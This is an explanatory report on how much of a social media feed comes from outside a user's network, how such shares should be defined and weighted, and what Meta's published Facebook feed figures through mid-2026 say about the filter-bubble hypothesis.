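# How much of a social media feed comes from outside a user's network, and what this says about filter bubbles

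## What a feed contains and what the filter-bubble hypothesis claims

A social media feed is the constantly updated list of posts a user sees on an app such as Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter) or TikTok. In the early years of Facebook and Twitter, the feed held posts from accounts the user had chosen. Today the platforms' software also adds posts from strangers. The out-of-network share of a feed is the fraction that comes from sources the user has not befriended, followed or joined. A filter bubble is the narrowed range of information a user sees when algorithms select whatever matches their past behaviour. A high out-of-network share is evidence against a filter bubble only if strangers' posts bring in things that friends' posts do not, which depends on which strangers the software picks and why.

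### Where the posts come from

Facebook is a useful example because its feed mixes many kinds of source. Users have friends, who must also agree to the connection. They can also follow Pages, which are the public profiles of businesses, celebrities and news outlets, and join groups, which work like discussion forums. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls posts from all these sources "connected content" in the glossary to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a regular publication on what Americans see in their Facebook feeds. In this report, "in-network posts" means the same thing. A post is in-network if the user has chosen to connect to its source, even if they have no connection to its author. For example, a user who joins a gardening group with thousands of members will see in-network posts by people they have never met.

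Out-of-network posts come from people, groups or accounts the user doesn't follow. Meta calls them "unconnected" in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). Facebook uses separate systems for connected and unconnected posts. The connected system starts by gathering what friends, followed Pages and joined groups have shared, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). The unconnected system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, starts from a portion of all public content on Facebook and looks for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Both systems then score the posts they have gathered and rank them.

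Feeds also contain advertisements. Most come from businesses the user does not follow, but they appear because someone paid for them, so anyone calculating an out-of-network share has to decide whether to include them in the total. Facebook users can avoid recommendations by switching to the "Following" view, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

AI-generated content fits less neatly into the division between in-network and out-of-network posts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Meta already had two large sets of content to draw on, one from friends and followed accounts and one from creators the user doesn't follow. He expected the company's image and video models to add a nearly infinite supply of personalized content. A video that a model makes to suit one user doesn't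 come from a stranger in the ordinary sense, but it would still count as out-of-network unless it arrived through an account the user follows.

All of this sorting relies on the follow graph, the record of who has befriended or followed whom. Edelson (2025) calls it the social graph in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* and points out that a platform may not need one, as TikTok shows.

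### Three ways a post can spread

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three basic designs for distributing posts. Suppose a beekeeper posts a video of a swarm.

Under the subscription model, the video goes only to the beekeeper's followers. Newspapers and cable channels work this way. Facebook and Twitter did too at first, because neither had a button for passing on someone else's post.

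That button turns the subscription model into the network model. A follower reshares the beekeeper's video to their own followers, some of whom reshare it in turn. The video may stop after one step or travel far from the beekeeper, depending on who decides to reshare it.

Under the algorithmic model, the platform predicts who is likely to watch, like or comment on the video and shows it to them. It bases this prediction mostly on behaviour, favouring people who have engaged with similar posts or who resemble others who have. People who don't follow the beekeeper may therefore see the video, and some followers may not.

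Under the subscription and network models, every post arrives through a source the user chose, so the out-of-network share is always zero. A stranger's video still counts as in-network if a friend or followed account reshared it. Under a pure algorithmic model, the follow graph has no influence, and posts from followed accounts appear only if they score well. The out-of-network share can then be very high.

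Narayanan stresses that the models are idealized and that real platforms mix them. Twitter was close to a pure network design until 2016, when it introduced a ranked feed. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, is the best-known example of the algorithmic design, while YouTube combines subscriptions with heavy use of algorithmic recommendations. Narayanan describes Facebook and Instagram as partway through a shift from the network design to the algorithmic one, under competitive pressure from TikTok.

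Platforms that show only posts from a user's network still tend to rank those posts with an algorithm. Few people scroll to the end, so most users never see the posts near the bottom. An algorithm can therefore filter a feed that contains no posts from outside the network, and the idea of the filter bubble began with a complaint about roughly that situation.

### The filter-bubble hypothesis

Eli Pariser, an American political activist who led the campaigning organisation MoveOn.org, popularised the term in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. The book opens with an anecdote from the spring of 2010, when oil was leaking from BP's Deepwater Horizon well and Pariser asked two friends with similar backgrounds and politics to look up "BP" on a search engine. *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) recounts that one friend got news, including links about the spill, and the other got investment information.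 In the other founding anecdote, Pariser told the New Statesman about seeing updates only from Facebook friends with agreeable politics, because the site had in effect edited out the rest.

A website earns more from advertising when its content feels personally relevant, so it records what each visitor clicks and likes. Software uses that record, and the records of similar people, to guess what the visitor will want next. The site shows things that fit the guess, then refines the guess based on how the visitor reacts. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, Pariser calls the result "a unique universe of information for each of us". Pariser concedes that people have always favoured media that suited their interests, but lists three new features of the bubble. Each person is alone in it, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. It is invisible, since Google does not tell users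 who it thinks they are. And people do not choose to enter it the way they choose to watch Fox News or read *The Nation*.

The worry extended beyond politics. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser said that what people are likely to click on, such as sex, gossip and matters close to home, differs from what they need to know. Few people clicked on news about Afghanistan, for example, even though there was a war there.

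The filter-bubble hypothesis is a causal claim that personalization narrows what a user sees compared with what the same user would otherwise see. A narrow feed is not enough to establish this, because the user may have befriended only like-minded people and would see a narrow feed under any design. Nor does a varied feed refute it, since the feed might have been more varied without personalization. Testing the hypothesis requires specifying what the user would otherwise see, and Pariser's two anecdotes imply different answers. For the BP searches, the alternative is a single page of results that everybody gets. For Facebook, it is everything the user's friends posted. The natural alternative is harder to name for a feed like TikTok's. It could be the most popular videos, a random sample, or videos from accounts the user follows, and a study might reach different conclusions with each.

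Researchers have complained about this looseness for years. Bruns, a media scholar, argues that Pariser never clearly defined the term, so researchers had to supply their own definitions to test it, and their results are hard to compare. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) read 40 empirical studies closely and sorted them by what they examined: what the recommendation system shows, what users then click or watch, or whether users' preferences harden over time. These can differ, since a system might show a varied selection to someone who clicks on the same three topics every day. What the system shows is the relevant measure for the make-up of a feed, though Pariser's fears about indoctrination and confirmation bias concern what happens afterwards.

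### Echo chambers

People often use "echo chamber" as a synonym for "filter bubble". "Echo chamber" is the older term in this debate, and Bruns traces it to a 2001 book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* takes its definition from a 2008 book by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, which describes an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can amplify the messages inside it and shield them from rebuttal. This definition doesn't specify a cause, so a person can build an echo chamber by hand, for example by following only accounts from one party and unfollowing relatives who disagree. The Reuters Institute reserves "filter bubble" for cases where ranking algorithms are the main cause and the user has made no active choice.

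Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction in different terms in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*. In self-selected personalisation people choose what they receive, and in pre-selected personalisation algorithms choose for them. Bruns does not accept this division. He proposes that an echo chamber forms when people preferentially *connect* with each other, and a filter bubble when they preferentially *communicate* with each other, in both cases excluding outsiders. Researchers can measure both from data on follows and replies. But his definition of a filter bubble leaves out the algorithm, and with it the causal claim that made Pariser's idea distinctive, so it is of limited use for studying what a recommendation system does to a feed.

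In practice, the effects of a user's choices and of the algorithm are hard to separate. Someone who likes every post from one party gives a ranking algorithm data it could use to produce a one-party feed, even if they never asked for one. A narrow feed also does not necessarily mean that its reader lives in an echo chamber, because the feed is only one source of information. The Reuters Institute points out that a person in a very partisan corner of Twitter may still watch the BBC in the evening and hear other views there.

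### Outside the network, outside the bubble

A post comes from outside a user's network if its source is neither an account the user follows nor a group the user has joined. The follow graph and the user's list of groups are enough to check this. Deciding whether the post comes from outside the user's bubble requires comparing its content with what the user usually sees, and choosing a basis for the comparison, such as subject or political side.

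A user who loves woodworking might be shown a video on cutting dovetail joints by a carpenter in another country whom they have never heard of. The video is out-of-network, but the platform picked it because it closely matches what the user already likes. TikTok (2023) warned that a system built for personalization and relevance may present "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos", which it called a "filter bubble". Almost every video in such a stream could still come from outside the user's network.

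Further down, the user's cousin has posted in support of the right-wing party. The post is in-network, since the two are friends on the platform, and it is also cross-cutting, meaning political content from the other side. The cousin is in the network because of family, not politics. Bruns emphasizes this feature of social media, which scholars call context collapse. Relatives, colleagues, old schoolmates and fellow hobbyists all end up in one list of contacts, and they seldom agree about everything. Bruns therefore doubts that an algorithm could identify a user's political allies among them. That seems too quick, because the algorithm does not need information about anyone's politics. If the user scrolls past the cousin's posts and lingers on those of like-minded friends, a system that ranks by predicted engagement may still move the cousin's posts down. Pariser believed this had happened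 on Facebook, and the posts that went missing were in-network.

A feed's out-of-network share and its cross-cutting share can move in opposite directions. Imagine a feed of 100 posts, of which 40 are woodworking videos by strangers and 60 come from the user's network. Of those 60, 12 come from the cousin and other contacts on the right. The out-of-network share is 40%, and the cross-cutting share is 12%. If the user switches to a view without recommendations and the same 60 posts remain, the out-of-network share falls to zero while the cross-cutting share rises to 20%.

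People tend to befriend people like themselves, so a system that recommended posts from random strangers would probably show users a good deal that was new to them. Some systems deliberately include a degree of novelty, which Edelson defines as the extent to which an algorithm introduces unfamiliar material instead of reinforcing known preferences, and treats as a design choice in its own right. Designers have a reason to include some unfamiliar material, because a user's reaction to it can reveal tastes the system had no record of, but they also have a reason to limit it, because the user may dislike it. Recommending strangers' posts therefore doesn't determine how much novelty a feed contains.

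How far a feed reaches beyond the user's own circle depends on two things that need separate measurements. One is the share of the feed that comes from outside the user's network. The other is how much of the feed differs from what the user already sees, whoever posted it.

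## Choosing what to count

Anyone calculating the out-of-network share of a feed has to decide which posts to include, which of those came from outside the user's network, and how much weight to give each one. These decisions can more than double the result for the same feed.

### A weighted fraction

Give each post $i$ in the feed a weight $w_i$. Let $o_i$ equal 1 if the post's source was outside the user's network when the platform showed it, and 0 if it was inside. The out-of-network share is then

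$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, o_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The numerator adds up the weights of the out-of-network posts, and the denominator adds up the weights of all the posts counted. If every post has a weight of 1, $S$ is a share of posts. If the weight is the number of times the user saw the post, $S$ is a share of views. If the weight is the number of seconds the user spent on the post, $S$ is a share of viewing time.

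Suppose a user scrolls through 20 items, seeing each one once:

- 4 posts that friends wrote themselves
- 2 posts by strangers that friends reshared
- 3 posts by strangers in groups the user has joined
- 3 posts from pages the user follows
- 6 recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow
- 2 advertisements from businesses the user does not follow

Suppose also that each recommended post holds the user for 15 seconds and every other post, advertisements aside, for 5.

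| What counts as out-of-network | What it is divided by | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended posts | All items | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| Recommended posts | Items other than advertisements | 6 / 18 | 33% |
| Recommended posts and advertisements | All items | 8 / 20 | 40% |
| All posts by authors the user does not follow | Items other than advertisements | 11 / 18 | 61% |
| Recommended posts, by time | Time on items other than advertisements | 90 s / 150 s | 60% |
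| All posts by authors the user does not follow, by time | Time on items other than advertisements | 115 s / 150 s | 77% |

The 11 posts by authors the user doesn't follow are the 6 recommendations, the 2 reshares and the 3 group posts. Two analysts could publish 60% and 61% for this feed and appear to agree, but the first figure is high because recommended posts hold the user's attention, and the second because so many posts by strangers reach the user through friends and groups.

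### Advertisements

Advertisements are better left out when the question is about the recommendation system, because advertisers bid for their places in the feed and the platform's commercial policy determines how many places there are. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia opinion rejecting a monopoly claim against Meta, describes how the company sets "ad load", the share of posts that are advertisements. Meta adjusts ad load for each user, partly based on how that user reacts to advertisements, and keeps it lower on Reels, its short videos. If 2 more advertisements were added to the 2 already in the 20-item feed, recommended posts would fall from 30% to 27% of all items, even though the system had recommended the same posts.

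Advertisements do belong in the total when the question is how much of the screen comes from sources the user chose. In the example, that is 12 of 20 items. An advertisement from a page the user follows is hard to classify, because the source is in the network but the page paid for the placement. Listing advertisements separately avoids this problem and lets readers calculate the share with or without them.

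### Reshares and group posts

When a friend reshares a stranger's post, the author is outside the user's network but the friend is inside it. It makes sense to count the post as in-network when studying the recommendation system, since it could have reached the user without a recommendation, and as out-of-network when studying how many unfamiliar people a user hears from.

The format of the data sometimes determines what counts as out-of-network. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected tweets from the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They recorded both the algorithmic feed and a chronological feed drawn only from accounts the participants followed. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, later sorted the accounts in that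 dataset by whether the participant followed them. In the chronological feed they counted about 7,400 followed accounts and 4,800 unfollowed ones, so 39% of the accounts appeared to be out-of-network even though the feed had no recommendations. They explain that this happened because the data listed each retweet under its original author.

The choice of what to count also matters on Facebook. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, friends' original posts make up less than 15% of what users see in the main feed. Another calculation put friends' share at 25%, but the court suggests that this figure may include posts friends had reshared.

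A quote post, in which someone adds a comment above another person's post, has two authors. Milli and colleagues asked participants about both the comment and the quoted tweet, whereas Efstratiou and colleagues, using the same data, counted only the quoting account.

A friend's "like" is harder to classify. *The User Behavior in Facebook and its Development from 2009 until 2014* (2015) notes that strangers' posts could appear in a user's feed because friends had interacted with them. A friend who likes a post has not necessarily decided to share it, but Facebook used the like as a reason to show the post. In a study of the algorithm, such posts therefore fit better with recommendations than with reshares.

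The safest course is to count reshares separately, so that readers can treat them as either in-network or out-of-network. Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026) did this in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, a study of a network similar to Twitter. Posts that a followed account had reshared drew 12.2% of the interactions they studied.

Group posts count as in-network but raise a similar problem. A user who joins a group hasn't picked out particular posts, as a friend does when resharing one, and if the group is busy, software decides which of its posts the user sees. Groups and pages together supplied about 30–35% of the content shown in Facebook feeds in 2021 and 2022, according to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), so counting group posts as out-of-network could change a published figure a good deal.

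Some posts, such as a friend's post in a group the user has joined, fit two categories. Researchers need a rule for counting each of these posts only once. Meta checks its categories in a fixed order and uses the first that fits.

### Which screens, and how far down

Social media apps have many screens besides the main feed. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) recorded the tweets that appeared in the desktop browsers of 243 X users in late 2023. During a week of normal use, the participants saw an average of 1,306 tweets each. Only 24.0% of these were in the algorithmic home timeline and 9.4% in the chronological one. The other 66.6% were on screens such as profile pages, the Explore feed and Communities.

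Wang and colleagues kept all of these screens in their analysis, arguing that a user who sees a stranger's tweet in the algorithmic timeline may open that person's profile and read many more. This makes sense for measuring a timeline's whole effect on what people see. But someone who opens a stranger's profile has chosen to read those posts, so counting them would inflate an estimate of how much out-of-network material the feed itself delivers.

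Leaving out a screen can raise or lower the out-of-network share. Reels on Facebook and Instagram come entirely from accounts the user has not friended or followed, the court found, while Stories, which disappear after 24 hours, come from friends and followed accounts. Excluding the Reels tab would therefore lower the share, and excluding Stories would raise it.

Researchers also cannot count everything in an algorithmic timeline as out-of-network. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) notes that X's algorithmic timeline mixes reordered posts from followed accounts with recommendations from other accounts, and that most studies do not separate the two. In Wang and colleagues' data, 72% of the tweets users saw in the two home timelines came from the algorithmic one, but some of those were from accounts they followed.

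The share can also depend on how many posts are counted, because rankings put different material at the top. Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets in each feed, leaving out advertisements and private accounts. Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of depth in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*. Before the 2018 Italian election, they set up six automated Facebook accounts that followed the same thirty pages. Five of the accounts also "liked" the pages of one political orientation. For the centre-left account, liked pages supplied more than 70% of posts in the top position, but a smaller share when lower positions were included. All thirty pages were in-network, so the experiment shows that a feed's composition can vary with depth, but not that the out-of-network share does. A share based on the first ten posts may not hold for someone who scrolls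 through a hundred.

### Posts, views and seconds

The share of distinct posts measures the range of material a platform selected, while the share of views measures how often the user saw it. Excluding advertisements, recommended posts would still be 33% of distinct posts if one of the six in the example appeared three times, but they would be 40% of views (8 out of 20).

Meta counts a view when a post fills at least half the screen for a quarter of a second, which can easily happen while a user scrolls past. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) collected the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, with 9.2 million views in total. In 24% of the views they could analyse, the user moved on before a fifth of the video had played. When a feed is measured by share of views, each of these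 counts as much as a video watched to the end.

Weighting by time corrects this but favours formats that take longer to consume. Someone can look at a friend's photo for two seconds and still care about it more than a half-minute clip. Viewing time may also be an estimate. TikTok's records gave only each video's start time, so Zannettou and colleagues estimated viewing time from the gap before the next video and treated gaps longer than 105 seconds as breaks.

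Outsiders can collect likes and replies more easily than views, and Failla and colleagues counted these interactions on Bluesky. But people may react more readily to accounts they follow. After 120 days of activity, Zannettou and colleagues' participants liked about 18% of videos from followed accounts and 12% of videos from other accounts. At those rates, if followed accounts supplied 10% of a user's views, they would receive about 14% of the user's likes, so the out-of-network share would be about 86% by likes and 90% by views.

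Reach, the number of different people who saw something at least once, is not a substitute for any of these weights. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, ranked websites by how often their links appeared in the Facebook feeds of 1,315 volunteers in the third quarter of 2021. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, came 9th by total appearances but 144th by the number of people who received its links, because a fairly small group received them repeatedly. Nearly every user of a modern feed probably sees at least one recommended post a day, but that doesn't show how much of the feed is recommended.

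### When to read the follow list

A source should count as in-network only if the user already followed it when they saw the post. Suppose a recommended video leads a user to follow its creator. If a researcher downloads the user's follow list a month later and applies it to the whole month, that first video will be counted as in-network, which hides a case in which a recommendation introduced the user to someone new.

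Zannettou and colleagues counted a video as coming from a followed account only if the user watched it after following. This precaution was worthwhile because their participants followed 40 accounts on average on the first day of their records and 350 after 120 days. Failla and colleagues also checked follow status at the time of each interaction. Using the latest follow status for the whole period causes less error when the period is short. Efstratiou and colleagues did this with data covering about two weeks, and follow status had changed in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

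### Pooling views or averaging users

With data from many users, there are two ways to arrive at a single percentage. One is to pool all the views and calculate one share. The other is to calculate a share for each user and average the results. If user $u$ has $n_u$ views and an out-of-network share of $S_u$, and there are $N$ users, then

$$S_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_u n_u S_u}{\sum_u n_u}, \qquad S_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u S_u$$

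The pooled share gives more weight to people who scroll more. Suppose Ana and Ben each see 100 posts a day, with out-of-network shares of 60% and 10%. The average of their shares and the pooled share are both 35%. A year later, Ana sees 400 posts a day with a share of 55%, and Ben still sees 100, with a share of 5%. The average has fallen to 30%, but the pooled share has risen to 45%, even though each user's own share has fallen. Such conflicts can also occur in real data. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019), which compares the two formulas for use in website experiments, cites a report from the Russian search company Yandex that they can change in different directions.

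The pooled and per-user shares can also agree. In Zannettou and colleagues' data, videos from followed accounts made up 10.3% of pooled views and about 10% of the median user's views, even though a quarter of participants watched fewer than 41 videos a day and another quarter watched more than 170.

Pooling suits questions about the platform as a whole, such as how much of its traffic goes to recommended posts. Averaging suits questions about the typical user, which include most questions about filter bubbles. Neither figure measures how much users differ, so a study should also report the spread. On Bluesky, the pooled share of interactions with posts neither written nor reshared by followed accounts fell during users' first eight weeks, but the individual share rose for about a third of users.

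### Three meanings of "new"

People often describe out-of-network posts as new to the user, but "new" can mean recently posted, from an unfamiliar author, or on an unfamiliar subject.

A post's age doesn't reliably show whether it came from a user's network. In the early 2010s, very old posts could reappear in Facebook feeds because a friend had just liked or commented on them. The evidence from TikTok is unclear. Zannettou and colleagues write that videos from followed accounts tended to be newer, but the medians they report show the opposite, at 3.29 days old for followed accounts and 1.21 days for the rest.

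Many people watch the same creator for months without pressing "follow", so an unfollowed author may still be familiar. Failla and colleagues identified a small group of Bluesky users, about 5% of those they sorted by behaviour, who interacted an average of 5.2 times with each author they had reached outside their network. A user may also follow a page and never see its posts. Measuring unfamiliarity therefore requires a history of what the user has seen. If the user in the 20-item example had already watched videos by four of the six recommended creators, recommended posts would still make up 33% of the feed, excluding advertisements, but those from unfamiliar creators would make up only 11%.

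Whether a video's subject is unfamiliar to a user depends on its content, not its creator. For each user, *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) separately calculates the fraction of videos from followed creators and an "exploit fraction", the proportion of videos that draw on interests the system has already detected. A woodworking video from a creator the user doesn't follow could count towards the exploit fraction if the user is a keen woodworker.

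### Matching the definition to the question

To measure how much a recommendation system adds to a feed, researchers should count recommended posts in the main feed, leave out advertisements, and credit reshares to the friend who shared them and group posts to the group. Views are the natural weight, because the system determines which posts appear but not how long the user looks at them. Viewing time is better for measuring attention. To measure how many strangers a user hears from, researchers should credit every post to its author, include posts from all screens, and check which authors the user has seen before. Testing the filter-bubble hypothesis requires the first measure, averaged over users, and a separate comparison of content.

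A published figure can be clear in very few words: "In March, recommended posts made up 33% of views in the main feed, leaving out advertisements and crediting reshares to the person who shared them, averaged over adult users in the United States." To be interpretable, a figure needs to state:

- the platform, the country, the dates and the users it covers
- the screens it includes, and how far down the feed it goes
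- whether it counts posts, views, seconds or interactions, and the minimum for a view
- whether advertisements are in the total, and on which side
- how it classifies reshares, posts that friends liked, and posts in joined groups
- the date of the follow list
- whether it pools views or averages users' own shares

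## Reading the figures that platforms publish

Meta publishes the make-up of one feed in one country, and its *Widely Viewed Content Report* answers many of the questions a reader needs to ask of a percentage. The latest edition covers April to June 2026. Meta divides the views in Facebook's main feed, which it calls Feed, among five sources:

| Source of the post | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
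| Friends | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups the user has joined | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Accounts the user follows publicly | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Unconnected posts | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Other | 12.8% | 13.8% |

Friends, groups and followed accounts together supplied 49.6% of views in the second quarter. Unconnected posts were the largest single category in both quarters.

Above this table, Meta writes that "by far" the most common experience in Feed is to see posts without links from friends or groups, but in the second quarter those posts made up 34.4% of views (19.9% from friends and 14.5% from groups), less than the 36.5% for unconnected posts without links. Meta's sentence would have been accurate in early 2022, when friends and groups supplied about 70% of views, so it may have been carried over from an older edition.

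By late November 2026, Meta had not published figures for the third quarter of 2026. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company planned to start publishing twice a year to match the reporting timetable of the European Union's Digital Services Act. The first of these releases, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), came out in March with the report on the last quarter of 2025. If Meta keeps to this schedule, the third-quarter figures should arrive in early 2027.

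### What Meta counts

According to the guide that accompanies the report, Meta counts a view when a post fills at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. The same threshold applies to videos and Reels, so a user doesn't have to watch one for it to count. Taken literally, the rule would exclude a friend's two-line update that never fills half a phone screen, but a recommended video would easily qualify. Meta doesn't explain in the guide how it treats short posts, but the rule could make friends' share look smaller than it is.

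The total counts only Feed views by people in the United States. It excludes advertisements and the paid views of promoted posts, but includes those posts' unpaid views. It also excludes Marketplace, the video section called Watch, and a carousel at the top of Feed. Reels count only when they appear in Feed, not when people watch them elsewhere in the app. The 36.6% therefore misses a good deal of out-of-network viewing on Facebook. Because it pools all users' views, the typical American user's share could be higher or lower.

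Meta checks its categories in a fixed order and assigns each post to the first one that fits: recommended content, friends, publicly followed accounts, groups, unconnected posts, other. A friend's post in a shared group therefore counts as a friend's post. Putting recommended content first could raise the out-of-network share, because a post that Facebook recommended would be counted as recommended even if it also came from a source the user follows. If recommended content is always unconnected, as Meta defines it, this overlap should be small, but Meta doesn't publish its size. The guide describes the order as running from most common to least common, which matches the 2026 tables but not the sentence about friends and groups.

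Reshares are harder to classify. In its list of the most-viewed posts, Meta credits every reshare to the original post. The guide doesn't specify whether the breakdown by source does the same, or whether it counts strangers' videos that friends reshared as friends' posts. If it counts them as friends' posts, the 20.2% attributed to friends includes an unknown amount of material by strangers.

According to the guide, Meta reviews these figures internally, but nobody outside the company has checked them. At least one error remains. The guide's glossary defines unconnected content as posts from friends, joined groups and followed Pages, which is the opposite of the report's definition.

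### The "other" category

Meta says its "other" category consists of less common products, such as Events, and "logging discrepancies" (problems in its records). The category accounts for 13.8% of views, nearly as much as groups, and the out-of-network share depends heavily on what is in it.

If every "other" view came from inside users' networks, the out-of-network share in the second quarter of 2026 was 36.6%. If every one came from outside, the share was 50.4%. Dropping the category from the total gives

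$$\frac{36.6}{100 - 13.8} = 42.5\%$$

This middle figure depends on a guess that the "other" views contain the same mix of in-network and out-of-network posts as the rest of the feed. A fair summary is that between 37% and 50% of views were out-of-network, as Meta defines its categories.

How "other" is treated matters less for the change between the two quarters. The share fell from 39.0% to 36.6% as reported, from 44.7% to 42.5% without "other", and from 51.9% to 50.4% with all of "other" included. Relabelling between "unconnected" and "other" can't account for the whole fall, because their combined share also fell. But one quarter's fall after years of growth doesn't establish that the trend on Facebook has reversed.

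### Five years of quarterly figures

Meta's first report covered the second quarter of 2021. In *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*, Stepanov, then a director of product management at the company, announced that 57% of the posts people saw were from family and friends. Stepanov linked this to earlier changes that had given friends and family more of the feed. Another 19.3% of posts came from Groups, 14.3% from followed Pages, and 9.5% from everything else.

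Meta's own summaries and press coverage provide figures for some of the later quarters. The Music 3.0 blog post *Widely Viewed Content* gives a rounded figure for the third quarter of 2021, and The Cryptonomist's *Meta* (2022) gives more exact ones for the fourth. Search Engine Journal listed all five categories from a report it viewed in May 2022, when the newest edition covered the first quarter. The agency 3rd and Lamar quoted figures that are probably from the end of 2022. For late 2023, the in-network totals come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2023* and *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2023*, and the remaining detail comes from MediaPost's *Facebook Users Go For Celebrity Gossip, Want Less Political Content In Feed*.

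The last two columns below apply the alternative treatments of "other" to each quarter that has enough detail.

| Quarter | In-network | Unconnected | Other | Unconnected, without "other" in the total | Unconnected plus "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2021 | about 90% | – | – | – | 9.5% |
| Q3 2021 | about 87% | – | – | – | about 13% |
| Q4 2021 | 86.8% | 10.7% | 2.5% | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| Q1 2022 | 85.3% | 11.7% | 3% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
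| Q4 2022 (probably) | nearly 75% | 16.8% | about 8% | about 18% | just over 25% |
| Q3 2023 | 65% | – | – | – | 35% |
| Q4 2023 | 62.7% | 25.8% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 37.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 48.1% | 39.0% | 12.8% | 44.7% | 51.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 49.6% | 36.6% | 13.8% | 42.5% | 50.4% |

The share of unconnected posts more than tripled between the end of 2021 and the spring of 2026. The rise began around the time Facebook introduced Reels in the United States. *Widely Viewed Content Report, Fourth Quarter 2021* (Stepanov, 2022) included Reels in its figures for the first time, after their launch in late September 2021.

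The "other" category has also grown, from 2.5% to 13.8%, so the range of possible out-of-network shares is much wider. But "other" can't explain the trend. Even if all of it was out-of-network in late 2021 and all of it was in-network in the second quarter of 2026, the combination least favourable to a rise, the out-of-network share would still have gone from 13.2% to 36.6%.

The first report's 57% and the latest 20.2% cover different categories, so they don't show that friends lost almost two-thirds of their share. In the 2022 figures that Search Engine Journal listed, the category was "followed friends and people", which could include a celebrity or a journalist whose personal profile the user followed. The current category covers only friends. In December 2024, Meta also renamed "Page Follower" as "Public Follower" because of a change in how it tracked public following. Some of the apparent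 decline in friends' posts may therefore be posts that moved from one in-network category to another. The in-network total is safer to compare over time, because such moves don't affect it.

The table omits the second quarter of 2024 because its figures contain a known error. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) put friends and groups at 73.5% of views and disclosed a bug that had set the share from followed Pages to zero. Two quarters earlier, friends, groups and Pages together supplied 62.7%. The bug may have moved Page views into different categories, but it could explain the rise of almost eleven points only if views from the unconnected or "other" categories had also moved. Including this quarter would show a sudden recovery of in-network posts that may never have happened.

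In its summaries for late 2023 and mid-2024, Meta highlighted that most views still came from sources people had chosen. In its summaries for the last two quarters of 2025, it instead highlighted the share of views that went to the 20 most popular web domains. By the first quarter of 2026, the share of views from sources people had chosen was below half.

### Links and popular posts

Two other numbers in the report are easy to misread as evidence about filter bubbles, and the first concerns links. In the second quarter of 2026, only 1.1% of views went to posts with a link to a site outside Facebook. Researchers often study exposure to news by tracking such links, but posts with links come from a different mix of sources than posts without them. Based on Meta's rounded figures, unconnected posts supplied roughly a fifth of the views of posts with links, compared with 37% for posts without.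 Publicly followed accounts supplied nearly half of the views of posts with links. Anyone who estimated Facebook's out-of-network share from links alone would get about half the figure for the whole feed.

The 20 most widely seen posts made up about 0.03% of all views over three months, and Meta remarks that different people seldom see the same content. This is weak evidence for Pariser's fear that each person is alone in a bubble, because people see so many posts that even a widely seen one has a tiny share of views. The top post reached 38.9 million accounts, or about one in six of the 240 million active American users cited in an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Two people can also see the same subject without seeing the same post, since a popular football match produces thousands of clips.

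### Friends' posts in the antitrust trial

Figures given by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia appear to show friends playing a smaller role than the quarterly report does. The court's figures come from evidence in the antitrust case against Meta, including internal breakdowns dated January 2025.

| Measure of friends' content | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Americans' time on the app | 17% | 7% |
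| Share of posts in the main feed | under 15% (original posts), or 25% by another count | 5% |

*Zuckerberg*, an article on the news site *The Keyword*, reports on a slide that Meta showed at the trial. It says the share of friends' content fell from 22% of time in 2023 to 17% on Facebook, and from 11% to 7% on Instagram. These figures agree with the court's statement that the share of time fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram over two years. However, the article describes the Instagram figures as shares of content viewed, while the court describes the 7% as a share of time. The unit matters because, as the court notes, Meta's own breakdown shows a gap between time spent and pieces of content viewed.

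Friends' posts took 17% of people's time, but the other 83% wasn't all spent on strangers' posts. It also includes joined groups and followed Pages, which are in-network, and may include advertisements and activities such as shopping on Marketplace. The court attributes the decline in friends' share mostly to friends posting less, but that doesn't show how large the out-of-network share is.

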